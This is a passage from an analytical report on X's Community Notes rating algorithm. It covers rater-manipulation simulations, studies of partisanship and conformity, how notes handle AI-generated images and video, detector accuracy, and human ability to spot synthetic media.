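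Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter that removes raters who often disagree with final verdicts. In their account, enough bad raters can shift the verdicts, and the filter then stops catching them. But the results hardly changed when the researchers switched the filter off. There is a simpler explanation based on the formula. In the 12 per cent case the honest raters have no political camps, so the strongest pattern in the data is a minority rejecting good notes that everyone else approves. The model probably uses its single axis for that pattern and treats the bad raters as the other side, whose agreement a note needs to be published. They agree with everyone else only about notes that fall short of the standard, which would explain why only those get published.

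### How far the simulations apply to X

Truong and colleagues used the code from June 2025, and X has changed its system since. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which also found weaknesses in the core of the algorithm, describes a defence now running on X that uses population-sampled ratings. X requests these ratings from randomly chosen contributors, so a bloc can't gather on a note and dominate the sample. However, random selection would not remove honest partisans or make lenient and strict raters more alike, and differences like these caused the simulated losses with honest raters.

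The simulated attacks also need many people, since a fifth of the raters in the June 2026 data would be more than 200,000 accounts. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1 per cent of raters cast 23.1 per cent of all ratings, so a much smaller group of heavy users could have comparable influence. The simulation also spread bad raters randomly across notes, whereas a real group can target one note, as Shadow of Ezra asked its Telegram subscribers to do. Small language communities are more exposed because they have fewer honest raters to outvote.

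*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds a number to the formula for how well each rater's votes track quality once ideology is removed. To test it on real ratings, Goyal and colleagues took 172,780 raters with at least 50 ratings each and replaced the votes of a random group. A third of the group voted strictly by ideology, a third voted at random, and a third always voted "helpful". With 1,000 altered raters, the number averaged 0.475 for them and 1.001 for the unaltered raters. In pairs of one altered and one unaltered rater, the unaltered rater had the higher number 96 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the method can spot careless or partisan voting, but 1,000 raters were only 0.6 per cent of the pool, far below the shares that broke the simulated system.

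### Whether raters became less partisan

A bridging rule might also change how people vote, since a strictly partisan vote achieves less under it. Bertani and colleagues looked for this change in English-language notes from July 2021 to September 2022, before and after Twitter replaced the 84 per cent rule at the end of February 2022. They fitted the bridging model to both periods to compare the scores. Their sample held 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, counting contributors active in both periods twice.

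After the change, fewer raters and notes had viewpoint scores at the two ends and more had scores in between. The raters still formed two camps, but less distinct ones.

Bertani and colleagues also linked pairs of contributors, positively if one mostly approved of the other's notes and negatively if one mostly rejected them. They then divided everyone into two camps so that as few links as possible were misplaced, meaning rejections within a camp or approvals between camps. They measured alignment by how much smaller the number of misplaced links was than it would be if the positive and negative signs were shuffled at random. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism, the share of links that are negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors had become more critical of each other, but their criticism followed the division between the camps less closely. That would happen if people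 began to reject some of their own camp's notes too.

The notes may also have improved, but the evidence is weak. Bertani and colleagues randomly sampled 80 notes from each period and had ten independent evaluators judge each one. They scored a note by subtracting the percentage who called it unhelpful from the percentage who called it helpful. The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because they sampled notes regardless of status, the test compares the quality of what contributors wrote and doesn't show whether bridging picked better notes to display than the old rule did.

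The study can't establish that the new algorithm caused any of these changes. Everyone switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group that kept the old rule. The number of raters also more than doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, and the news changed. When Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the raters who were active in both periods, the results held: alignment fell further, to 0.620, and antagonism rose further, to 0.446. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the same people may have been rating different subjects, and the study does not compare topics.

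Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters with at least 50 ratings were still split into two camps in June 2026. Their viewpoint scores had two peaks, and the split was sharper among those with more than 100 ratings. Contributors also mostly write for their own side, with 71.2 per cent of notes falling in their author's camp.

### Rating to match the expected result

Ratings may become less partisan without becoming more honest. Since September 2022, the rating impact score has given raters a reason to approve a note they expect to become Helpful, whatever they think of it. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happened by comparing ratings from June to September 2022 with ratings from October 2022 to May 2023.

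Researchers found that raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint axis moved towards the larger side. The smaller side's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's side and how they rated it fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

Raters on the smaller side also turned away from controversial subjects. The share of their ratings that went to notes on those subjects fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's. The chance that a post got a Helpful note rose from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent on uncontroversial subjects, but only from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent on controversial ones. Twitter relaxed its standard for Helpful at about the same time, which helps explain why both figures rose.

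These findings fit conformity, but most of them would also fit raters who had become fairer. When people stop voting by party, their viewpoints predict their votes less well and they move towards the centre. Conformity better explains why the smaller side moved and why its members avoided contested notes. The timing makes the cause harder to identify, however, because Twitter opened the programme to the whole United States that same October and the midterm elections followed in November. Comparing the same people before and after rules out newcomers as the cause, but they were now rating in a larger programme and during an election campaign.

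If raters do conform, collecting more ratings won't correct the error. Alimohammadi and colleagues model each vote as a weighted average:

vote = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

The weight ρ (rho) is 1 for a fully independent rater, and the model assumes that it is lower on more controversial notes. A rater who privately scores a note at 0.2, expects it to succeed with a score of 0.9, and gives both equal weight will vote 0.55, which looks like mild support. Other raters who expect the same verdict shift their votes in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that in this case the estimated scores settle on wrong values for at least some notes, however many people rate. The model also places moderate members of the smaller side on the larger side, so their agreement with the majority no longer counts as agreement across viewpoints.

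The proposed remedy is to weight raters by how predictable their votes are instead of by whether they match the verdict. The software would first fit the usual model and measure how far each rater's votes typically fall from its predictions. It would then fit the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by their average squared error, so a rater who is typically off by 0.1 would count nine times as much as one who is typically off by 0.3. Someone who often disagrees with the majority would keep their influence as long as their votes were predictable.

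On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's votes with an average error 5.7 per cent lower than X's and a median error 28 per cent lower. But predicting votes well is different from choosing good notes, because a rater who always votes with one party is also easy to predict and so might gain influence under this scheme. Goyal, Arora and Goel designed their quality measure to take influence away from such raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues also leave open whether their scheme would change how people vote, which was the problem it was meant to solve.

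### Disagreements that a single axis leaves out

The strong result against one-sided notes applies only to the division that the axis represents, and how closely the axis follows the main political divide varies by country. In the 13 countries they studied, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether an account's place on that divide predicted which way the notes on its posts leaned. It ordered a pair of accounts correctly 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance, ranging from 73 per cent in Israel to 85 per cent in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also partly reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

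The attitude that the axis leaves out can predict votes better than the one it captures. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict votes on two others, COVID-19 and Ukraine. On both, adding a second axis reduced the prediction error by more than the first axis had. Raters therefore have a second viewpoint that carries over from one topic to another. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, but it may not be, since part of it could reflect region or language.

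The rule behaves much like an ordinary majority vote when raters split along a division that the axis misses. Suppose a country is divided by politics and by religion, but the axis captures only left and right. A note on a religious dispute gets 100 ratings. All 65 raters from the larger religion approve it and all 35 from the smaller one reject it, with left and right equally represented in both groups. The ratings have no left-right slant, so f_n is zero. With the constants from the earlier worked example, the note's score is 0.44, which is over the threshold, so X would show it unless another filter stopped it.

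Real notes behave somewhat like this. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5 per cent of those that united left and right but split raters on the second axis. That is about half the overall rate, but about 20 times the rate for notes that split left and right but united raters on the second axis. The second axis may also help explain why notes on Israel and Gaza did worst in the table despite having less left–right slant than notes on elections or immigration. The Israel and Gaza notes spread about as widely along the second axis as along the first.

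X could require agreement on both axes. This would protect the smaller religion in the example, but it would also make notes easier to block, because two divisions create four groups instead of two, and any one of them could keep a note hidden by refusing to support it.

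## What notes on AI-generated images, video and text have done so far

X publishes notes on AI and technology at about twice the rate of notes overall, but that category covers all technology, so the rate doesn't show how notes fare against fake pictures and videos. To find that out, researchers have to identify the notes that call something AI-generated, and their results depend a good deal on how they do it.

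Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, searched notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for phrases such as "deepfake" and checked the posts they were attached to. They found 556 posts with synthetic images or videos, which had drawn more than 1.5 billion views. About three quarters were images, and many of those were jokes. The most viewed included a picture of Elon Musk (77 million views) and one of a Netflix-themed restaurant that doesn't exist (69 million). Videos were more worrying because 58.2 per cent were political. One showed a fake Joe Biden announcing a military draft. Synthetic media peaked at just over 0.6 per cent of noted posts in March 2023, after the release of the image generator Midjourney V5, and then settled at about 0.2 per cent.

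### Building a dataset out of notes

Chrysidis and colleagues' CONVEX dataset covers five years and contains more than 150,000 pairs of a note and the post it corrects. About 22,000 of the pairs concern AI-generated media.

Chrysidis and colleagues began with all 1,806,168 notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that marked a post as misleading, and kept those that mentioned a picture or a video with words such as "photo" and "footage". According to their supplement, this left 112,629 notes on images and 133,682 on videos. They then fetched the posts and excluded those that their authors had deleted or X had suspended, which left 66,135 image pairs and 86,131 video pairs.

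Nearly two in five matches therefore dropped out, probably not at random. Users are more likely to delete their posts when a note is displayed on them, so CONVEX probably contains too few displayed notes.

Software sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media. It assigned one label from keywords in the note, such as "photoshopped" for edited media and "synthetic image" for AI-generated media. Gemma 3, a model that can process both text and images, assigned another based on the post, its media and the note. Where the two labels differed, Gemma 3 ran again with the keyword label as a hint, and the majority of the three labels decided the category. Of the image pairs, 60.2 per cent were labelled miscaptioned, 23.3 per cent edited and 16.3 per cent AI-generated. For the video pairs, the figures were 75.6, 9.3 and 12.8 per cent.

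Chrysidis and colleagues then checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 for each combination of category and medium. For images, their labels matched the software's on 91 per cent of the AI-generated pairs, 95 per cent of the edited ones and 92 per cent of the miscaptioned ones. For videos, the figures were 87, 88 and 91 per cent. The sorting is good enough to compare large groups, but about one in eight videos in the AI-generated group may belong elsewhere. The check tests the sorting more than the accuracy of the notes. If a note wrongly labels a genuine video as synthetic, the software is likely to repeat the error, and a person with no better evidence may do the same.

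The monthly number of pairs about AI-generated media rose steadily and tended to jump when new generators came out. Image notes increased after OpenAI added image generation to the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, and video notes increased after the generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 were released. The obvious explanation is easier access to good tools, but contributors may also have become quicker to suspect AI, which would raise the count even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

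### How far the fakes spread

To compare how far the categories spread, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1 per cent for its month and medium. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio of 1 means the category is equally common among viral posts and all posts.

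AI-generated images' share of viral noted images averaged 1.56 times their share of all noted images. In a month when 16 per cent of noted images were AI-generated, about 25 per cent of the viral ones would be. The average ratio was 1.25 for AI-generated videos, 1.02 for edited images, 1.13 for edited videos, 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos.

The comparison is only with other posts on X that attracted a note. Each month's ratio is also based on few posts. The image set averages roughly 2,000 pairs a month, which yields about 20 viral posts, so one more AI-generated image among them would raise that month's ratio by about 0.3. The average over more than two years is much steadier.

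*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate sample of 82,076 posts that had at least one Helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. The study used Gemma 3 to classify a post as AI-generated if a Helpful note referred to AI-generated content. It classified 6,024 posts, or 7.33 per cent, this way. This percentage and Corsi and colleagues' 0.2 per cent don't show a trend, because the first is a share of posts with Helpful notes and the second is a share of posts with any note.

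On average, the AI-generated posts got 40 per cent more views, 48 per cent more likes and 17 per cent more reposts than the other misleading posts. Factors other than AI explain some of the difference. For example, AI-generated posts contain more pictures and videos, which attract more likes and reposts than plain text. When Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for media type, topic, account size and several other factors, the advantage shrank to 12 per cent for views and 19 per cent for likes but barely changed for reposts, at 16 per cent.

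People respond to AI-generated posts mostly by liking them. Chrysidis and colleagues found that miscaptioned posts consistently drew more reposts and replies relative to likes. That may be partly why AI-generated media takes longer to get a note. A false caption may start an argument that attracts people who look things up, while a striking picture can collect likes for hours without anyone asking where it came from. This is a guess, since the study doesn't test whether replies bring notes sooner.

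### Later notes, easier agreement on video

The table gives the CONVEX results on how contributors responded. A "verdict" here means either Helpful or Not Helpful.

| Media | Median hours to first note | Notes per post | Posts with a verdict on at least one note | Share of verdicts that were Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 | 1.89 | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 8.5 | 1.85 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
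| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 1.78 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 | 1.85 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 | 1.83 | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 | 1.61 | 36.2% | 81.4% |

The last two columns have different denominators. The first is a share of the posts in the category, all of which had at least one note. Chrysidis and colleagues describe the second as the share of notes rated Helpful, but it must count only the notes that reached a verdict. If 81.4 per cent of all notes on AI-generated videos were Helpful, far more than 36.2 per cent of those posts would have a verdict.

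Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how often a post ended up with a Helpful note. The rate is about 29 per cent for AI-generated videos and 21 per cent for each of the other two kinds of video. For images, it is about 21 per cent for both AI-generated and edited ones and 19 per cent for miscaptioned ones. AI-generated videos were therefore much more likely than other videos to end up with a Helpful note, but there was almost no such difference for images.

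Chrysidis and colleagues write that AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly" once someone has flagged it. Their evidence is that AI-generated videos needed 1.26 notes per post before one got a verdict, against 1.41 for miscaptioned videos. Their table doesn't measure the hours between a note and its verdict, but it shows that the first note took more than two hours longer to appear on AI-generated media than on miscaptioned media. Delays in general are much longer than that gap, and a post can collect most of its views before any note appears.

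They suggest that raters agree more easily because generated media contains visible flaws and because notes can cite detection tools. Neither explanation has been tested, and there are others. For example, some generators put a visible mark on their output, and a note that points to the mark is hard for either side to dispute. In a sample of posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found a visible sign of AI, such as a watermark or caption within the picture, on 31 of 141 generated or computer-rendered posts.

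The subjects of AI-generated posts may also be less divisive. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, 38.8 per cent of the AI-generated posts were about politics, compared with 46.9 per cent of the others, and 18.7 per cent were about entertainment, compared with 9.9 per cent. But subject alone can't easily explain why the advantage appears for videos and not for images, unless videos and images also differ in subject. They did in Corsi and colleagues' small sample, but the videos were more political, which should have made agreement harder.

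### What notes cite as proof

Notes on AI-generated images usually say that the images are AI-generated. In CONVEX, 60.6 per cent of these notes mention AI or a particular AI system, as do 53.0 per cent of notes on AI-generated videos, compared with between 2 and 3 per cent for miscaptioned and edited media. The other notes on AI-generated images use different evidence, such as a comparison with the real place, although the software may have misclassified a few.

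Fewer notes name a particular system: 9.5 per cent of those on AI-generated images and 12.3 per cent of those on AI-generated videos. Of all the image notes that do, 46.8 per cent name Grok, the AI assistant built into X, 16.0 per cent ChatGPT and 14.5 per cent Gemini. Of the video notes, 39.4 per cent name Grok and 37.2 per cent Sora. The published shares imply that roughly 1,500 notes mention Grok, or about 1 per cent of the dataset.

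A note may name an AI tool as the source of the media, such as Sora for a video, or cite a chatbot's opinion, such as Grok's, as evidence that the media is fake. Grok may be named for either reason because it also generates images. Chrysidis and colleagues found that a substantial share of the names occur inside links, often to Grok's replies on X or to shared conversations with Grok or ChatGPT. Contributors who post such links are citing a chatbot as evidence, but the study doesn't count them separately.

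For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether something was true. Of the 30,390 answers they recovered, 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave no support. A link to a Grok reply satisfies X's rule on sources, but in most cases a reader who follows it will find no named source or link.

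Wack and Warren put 600 of the questions to Perplexity, another AI system that searches the web. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. This agreement shows that Grok's verdicts are far from random, but it is weak evidence of how well Grok judges images and video. Only 5 per cent of the answers they studied concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and two systems that read the same web pages can repeat the same error.

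Google's models add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the images they make, and users can ask Gemini to check for it. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them again. Most of the original markers had disappeared, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find those companies' markers. A note that reports such a watermark therefore has much firmer support than one that relies on a chatbot's assessment of the shadows in an image. Finding no watermark proves little, because not every generator adds one.

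### Six detectors tested on the noted images

Chrysidis and colleagues also tested how well six automated systems recognise the images that contributors had written notes about. They took all 10,866 images in the AI-generated class from 2023 to 2025 and added an equal number from the miscaptioned class, matched by year, to represent genuine photographs. Three of the systems are specialised detectors, which look for technical traces that generators leave. The other three are general models that accept pictures, and they were given only the image and asked to answer "AI" or "real".

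| System | Kind | AI images recognised | Genuine images wrongly called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Specialised | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | Specialised | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

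Half the images are in each class, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best result is 69.9 per cent accuracy. Grok recognised barely half of the AI images and classified about one in five genuine photographs as fake, so a contributor who cites its classification of a picture is offering weak evidence.

The balanced test also makes the systems look more useful than they would be in practice, where genuine pictures outnumber generated ones. In a sample of 1,000 CONVEX images that kept its ratio of miscaptioned to AI-generated images, 787 would be genuine and 213 generated. GPT-5-mini would correctly flag about 117 of the generated images and wrongly flag about 119 of the genuine ones. About half of its warnings would be wrong, even though it wrongly flags fewer genuine images than any of the other systems.

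All six systems got worse at recognising AI images between early 2023 and late 2025. RINE's hit rate fell from 74.7 to 39.3 per cent and BFree's from 70.7 to 41.7 per cent. The general models declined less, Gemma 3 from 82.2 to 62.2 per cent and Grok from 61.1 to 45.7 per cent. The rate at which the systems wrongly flagged real images hardly changed, which means they increasingly mistook newer fakes for photographs rather than becoming more cautious in general.

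Part of the decline may come from overlap between the test images and the models' training data. The general models learned from large amounts of web data, and Chrysidis and colleagues note that it may have included some of the test images. Older images have had more time to circulate, so this overlap may have raised the scores for 2023 more than those for 2025.

Image generators and detectors have both changed since the CONVEX test, which includes no images from 2026. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the image generators available on 1 October 2026, including GPT Image 2.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0. Some of the new generators can search the web for pictures of a real place before drawing it, and users can fix a flaw by asking for another edit. If the generator draws a building accurately, a note that compares the fake with satellite imagery will have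 fewer errors to point out. Newer detectors and general models may also do better than the six in the test, two of which were small or fast versions even when Chrysidis and colleagues used them.

### When the answer key comes from the notes

The test treats the CONVEX labels as the truth, and those labels depend partly on the text of the notes. If a contributor wrongly describes a genuine photograph as AI-generated and the software labels it that way, the test records a miss when a detector correctly identifies the photograph as real. If a note describes a synthetic picture as an old photograph, the test records a false alarm when a detector correctly identifies the picture as synthetic.

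The hand check differed from the software on 9 per cent of the AI-generated image pairs. Even if all of those images were genuine, GPT-5-mini's hit rate on the truly synthetic ones would rise only from 55 to about 59 per cent, and Gemma 3's from 70 to about 74, which is too little to change the overall result.

Wrong labels can't easily explain the decline either. If they were the only cause of the fall in RINE's hit rate, about 80 per cent of the images labelled AI-generated in late 2025 would have to be genuine. For Grok, which declined least, the figure would be nearly 40 per cent. Contributors are unlikely to be wrong that often. Still, a smaller rise in mistaken notes could account for some of the drop, and the hand check would miss any mistakes the checkers also made.

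The results for Gemma 3 need further caution because it also helped produce the labels. When it sorted the pairs, it had the note as well as the image, which gave it more information than it had in the test. But if it tends to flag the same images in both tasks, its measured hit rate will be too high. This may account for some of its lead, as it had the highest hit rate of the six.

Corsi and colleagues' count has a similar weakness. They discarded 13 posts whose media was not synthetic, but they judged this by the consensus of the notes, as their codebook specified.

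Contributors can write a note saying that a suspected picture is genuine, but X doesn't show such notes to the public. Wack and Warren examined X's code and found that the rules for rating a note Helpful skip every note that marks a post as not misleading. X says it plans to change this. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors had written 2,981 such notes on posts of all kinds that users had asked Grok about. X had displayed none of them, although raters found them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6 against 50.0 per cent of ratings). CONVEX also leaves these notes out, because it starts from notes that call a post misleading, so it can't show how often contributors defended a real photograph against the charge that AI made it.

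### Fakes that nobody flagged

Every study based on notes misses the posts that fooled everyone or that nobody bothered to write about. CONVEX's figure of 36.2 per cent is the chance of a verdict for an AI-generated video that at least one contributor had already written about. The chance for AI-generated videos in general must be lower, but nobody knows by how much. Even posts that people openly doubt often have no note. In Wack and Warren's final sample of 29,294 posts, all of which someone had asked Grok to verify, 84.4 per cent had none.

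The fakes that don't get notes are probably also the more convincing ones. Drolsbach and colleagues had Gemma 3 rate how believable each noted post was, and it rated 76.8 per cent of the AI-generated posts low, against 61.5 per cent of the other misleading posts. These ratings don't show that AI-generated fakes are less believable in general. The researchers told the model that all the posts had been flagged as misleading, which may have influenced its ratings, and crude fakes are the easiest for contributors to catch. If convincing fakes rarely get a note, a sample of noted posts will make AI-generated media look less believable than it is.

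To avoid this, Rijsbosch and colleagues had experienced coders check 500 posts for synthetic media, whether or not anyone had questioned them. The coders identified 177 as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, but they missed some. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label from the platform, and they had spent a long time on each without finding clear signs. A contributor who sees a post while scrolling is unlikely to do better.

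Another way is to use detection software. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) analyses images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the vote with a detector trained on many generators, explicitly as an alternative to studies that rely on notes. This can find images that no one has questioned, but the accuracy of the count depends on the detector, and the CONVEX results show that detectors can quickly become less accurate when new generators appear.

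### AI-written text

Almost all of this evidence concerns pictures and video. CONVEX includes only notes that mention an image or a video, Corsi and colleagues counted only posts with media, and Rijsbosch and colleagues coded only what was visible in the posts. None of these studies measures how often notes identify AI-written text, how often such notes are rated Helpful or how often they are right.

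The closest thing to a measurement of notes on AI-written text is a by-product of Drolsbach and colleagues' study. Their definition of AI-generated content included text, and 12.6 per cent of their 6,024 AI-generated posts had no media attached. That is about 760 posts in two years, or less than 1 per cent of the full sample. Not all of these are examples of AI-written text, since the paper's example of a post without media links to a deepfake hosted elsewhere.

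The number is low partly because contributors have much less evidence to cite when a post is text. For a picture, they may find the original photograph, a watermark, an impossible detail or a view of the same street from another camera. A chatbot's paragraph has no original to compare it with, and a fluent style is not evidence that raters can check, so contributors who think a post is AI-written can rarely show it.

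A note often doesn't need to say whether AI wrote a post. If a post claims that a vaccine has killed thousands of people, a note can refute the claim with official figures. Drolsbach and colleagues' method would then count the post as ordinary misinformation, because the note doesn't mention AI. Their sample has about 23,000 posts without media in that category, and an unknown number of them may be AI-written.

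Who wrote a text matters more when a post deceives readers about who is speaking, as with an invented eyewitness or hundreds of accounts run by one operator. Such posts may contain no false fact to correct, and a note under a single post can't easily show a pattern across many accounts.

Generated images of text are easier to check. Wu and colleagues describe how image generators can now produce readable notices, invoices and screenshots, and cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about fabricated corporate notices. A contributor can check such a notice against the company's website, and the note doesn't have to establish which program made the image.

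## When raters of every viewpoint make the same mistake

Bridging uses no separate information about whether a picture is real, so it can catch only errors that some raters make and others don't. If both sides make the same mistake, their ratings agree, and the model counts their mistaken approval towards the note's score.

Baxter's argument that agreement leads to accuracy depends on some raters being able to find a note's faults. People looking at a synthetic photograph all see the same pixels, so they are more likely to make the same mistake than opponents in a political argument, who often know different facts.

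### Three cases in numbers

Suppose 20 raters from each side rate a note that calls a picture or video AI-generated. The table uses the constants from the earlier worked example.

| Case | The note is | Approval on each side | Note score | Viewpoint score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can see the fake | True | 90% and 90% | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Belief splits by party | True | 90% and 20% | 0.31 | 0.59 | No |
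| The fake fools both sides | True | 30% and 30% | 0.11 | 0 | No |
| Both sides doubt real footage | False | 80% and 80% | 0.51 | 0 | Yes |

A Halloween video of costumed retirement village residents, which has 1.9 million likes on Instagram, fits the top row. A community note said AI had made it. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, pointed out a necklace that disappears and a ring that extends past its wearer's finger. Anyone can check those details, and neither political party has a stake in the answer.

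The note in the second row is true, but it fails on both score and slant. The formula would give a false note with the same ratings the same result, so keeping out partisan errors also means rejecting some true notes.

The last two rows are examples of the third case, in which both sides make the same mistake. More ratings don't correct it. With 400 raters instead of 40, the false note's score would rise from 0.51 to 0.62, while the true note's would reach only 0.13. X's population-sampled ratings wouldn't help either, because a random sample of contributors would make the same mistake. The true note also meets the test that X added for Not Helpful, since approval is 30 per cent on both sides. If it gets that status, the raters who recognised the fake lose rating impact.

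### How well people recognise AI-generated media

In recent studies, people's accuracy at telling AI-generated images from real ones ranges from just above chance to about 85 per cent, depending largely on which images the researchers chose. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) picked 120 difficult images, some real and some made with Midjourney, and 165 users were right 54 per cent of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found 84.7 per cent accuracy on AI portraits and 85.7 per cent on real ones, with accuracy falling from 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties to 71.8 per cent for those in their fifties. The AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer generators since.

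Portraits are an easier test than the pictures that matter most for notes. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that people recognised 58.3 per cent of AI images of everyday scenes but only 39.6 per cent of those in more sensitive, high-stakes settings. They were right about roughly 80 per cent of the real images in each group.

For video, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Viewers recognised 79 per cent of the clips animated by software from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those Google's Veo 3 made from a text description. They correctly identified 64 per cent of the real clips, but only 48 per cent of the real nature footage. The study's averages imply that viewers called about 47 per cent of all the clips AI-generated, slightly fewer than the true half, although the paper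 concludes that viewers tend to assume AI. Each technique had only six clips, so one unusually good or bad clip could change its average a lot.

People also struggle to recognise AI-generated text and voices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises studies in which people mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute text conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. A post on X gives a reader far less text than a five-minute conversation does.

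Contributors may be better at this than the people in these experiments, since they choose to do the work. The nearest comparison is r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, checked the forum's collective verdict on 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer. The forum was right on 72.3 per cent of them. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI ones. The forum as a whole leaned towards the wrong answer on a quarter of the posts, so pooling enthusiasts' opinions doesn't remove the errors they share.

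### What these error rates would do to notes

At 40 ratings, a note needs about 66 per cent approval on each side to reach 0.40. If raters approved an "AI-generated" note whenever they thought the picture was AI, the share who thought so could be compared with that threshold. Two more studies measured how well people judge still images. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images that had circulated on social media. They recognised 81.8 per cent of the AI images but only 64.1 per cent of the authentic photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports average accuracy of 76 per cent on AI images and 74 per cent on real ones, but accuracy varied very widely between images. Only 28 per cent of viewers were right about the most doubted real photograph.

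| Material | Viewers who called it AI | An "AI-generated" note is | Note score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI images on political subjects | 82% | True | 0.53 | Yes |
| Videos animated from a still image | 79% | True | 0.51 | Yes |
| Videos made by Veo 3 from text | 43% | True | 0.21 | No |
| Real nature footage | 52% | False | 0.29 | No |
| Authentic political photographs | 36% | False | 0.15 | No |
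| The most doubted real photograph | 72% | False | 0.45 | Yes |

Shared mistakes mostly stop true notes from passing. When people can barely tell real from fake, approval is near 50 per cent on both sides, so neither true nor false notes pass. As a result, good fakes go unlabelled much more often than real footage gets labelled as fake. A false note passes only if most raters on both sides are convinced of the same wrong answer, and on average people are not that suspicious of real pictures.

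Averages don't show the exceptions, though, and contributors write notes about pictures that look wrong to somebody. A real photograph with strange lighting or an odd hand is much more likely than an ordinary one to attract an "AI-generated" note, so raters will see more photographs like the one in the bottom row than a random sample would contain.

Suspicion also seems to be growing. On r/RealOrAI, the odds that the forum would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16 per cent a month over the year Elmas studied. Its accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The same trend among Community Notes raters would make notes that call content AI-generated more likely to pass, whether they are true or false.

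Nobody has measured how common each of the three cases is on X. Raters can evidently see many of the fakes that contributors flag, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that 81.4 per cent of the verdicts on notes about AI-generated videos were Helpful. But that figure leaves out notes that never reached a verdict, which would include notes on convincing fakes. After the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in 2026, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*, found 11 posts with AI-generated pictures or videos of the war on which X displayed a note, and at least 38 notes on such posts that X had not displayed. Some of the 38 may have lacked ratings, some may have split raters by party, and others may have concerned fakes that most raters believed, but these cases are hard to tell apart from the outside.

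### Party affects belief in real footage more than in fakes

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked a representative sample of Americans in autumn 2020 to pick out deepfakes, videos that AI had fabricated, from a feed of news clips. Party made more difference to how people judged the authentic clips than the deepfakes. WashU, Lucas's university, reports in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* that 50 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. A real clip of Donald Trump urging caution over COVID-19 was believed by 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats.

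*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports a similar result with newer material. Participants often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their politics. Bridging handles this kind of error well because a false note on a genuine but embarrassing clip will appeal mainly to the side the clip embarrasses, and the other side can block the note.

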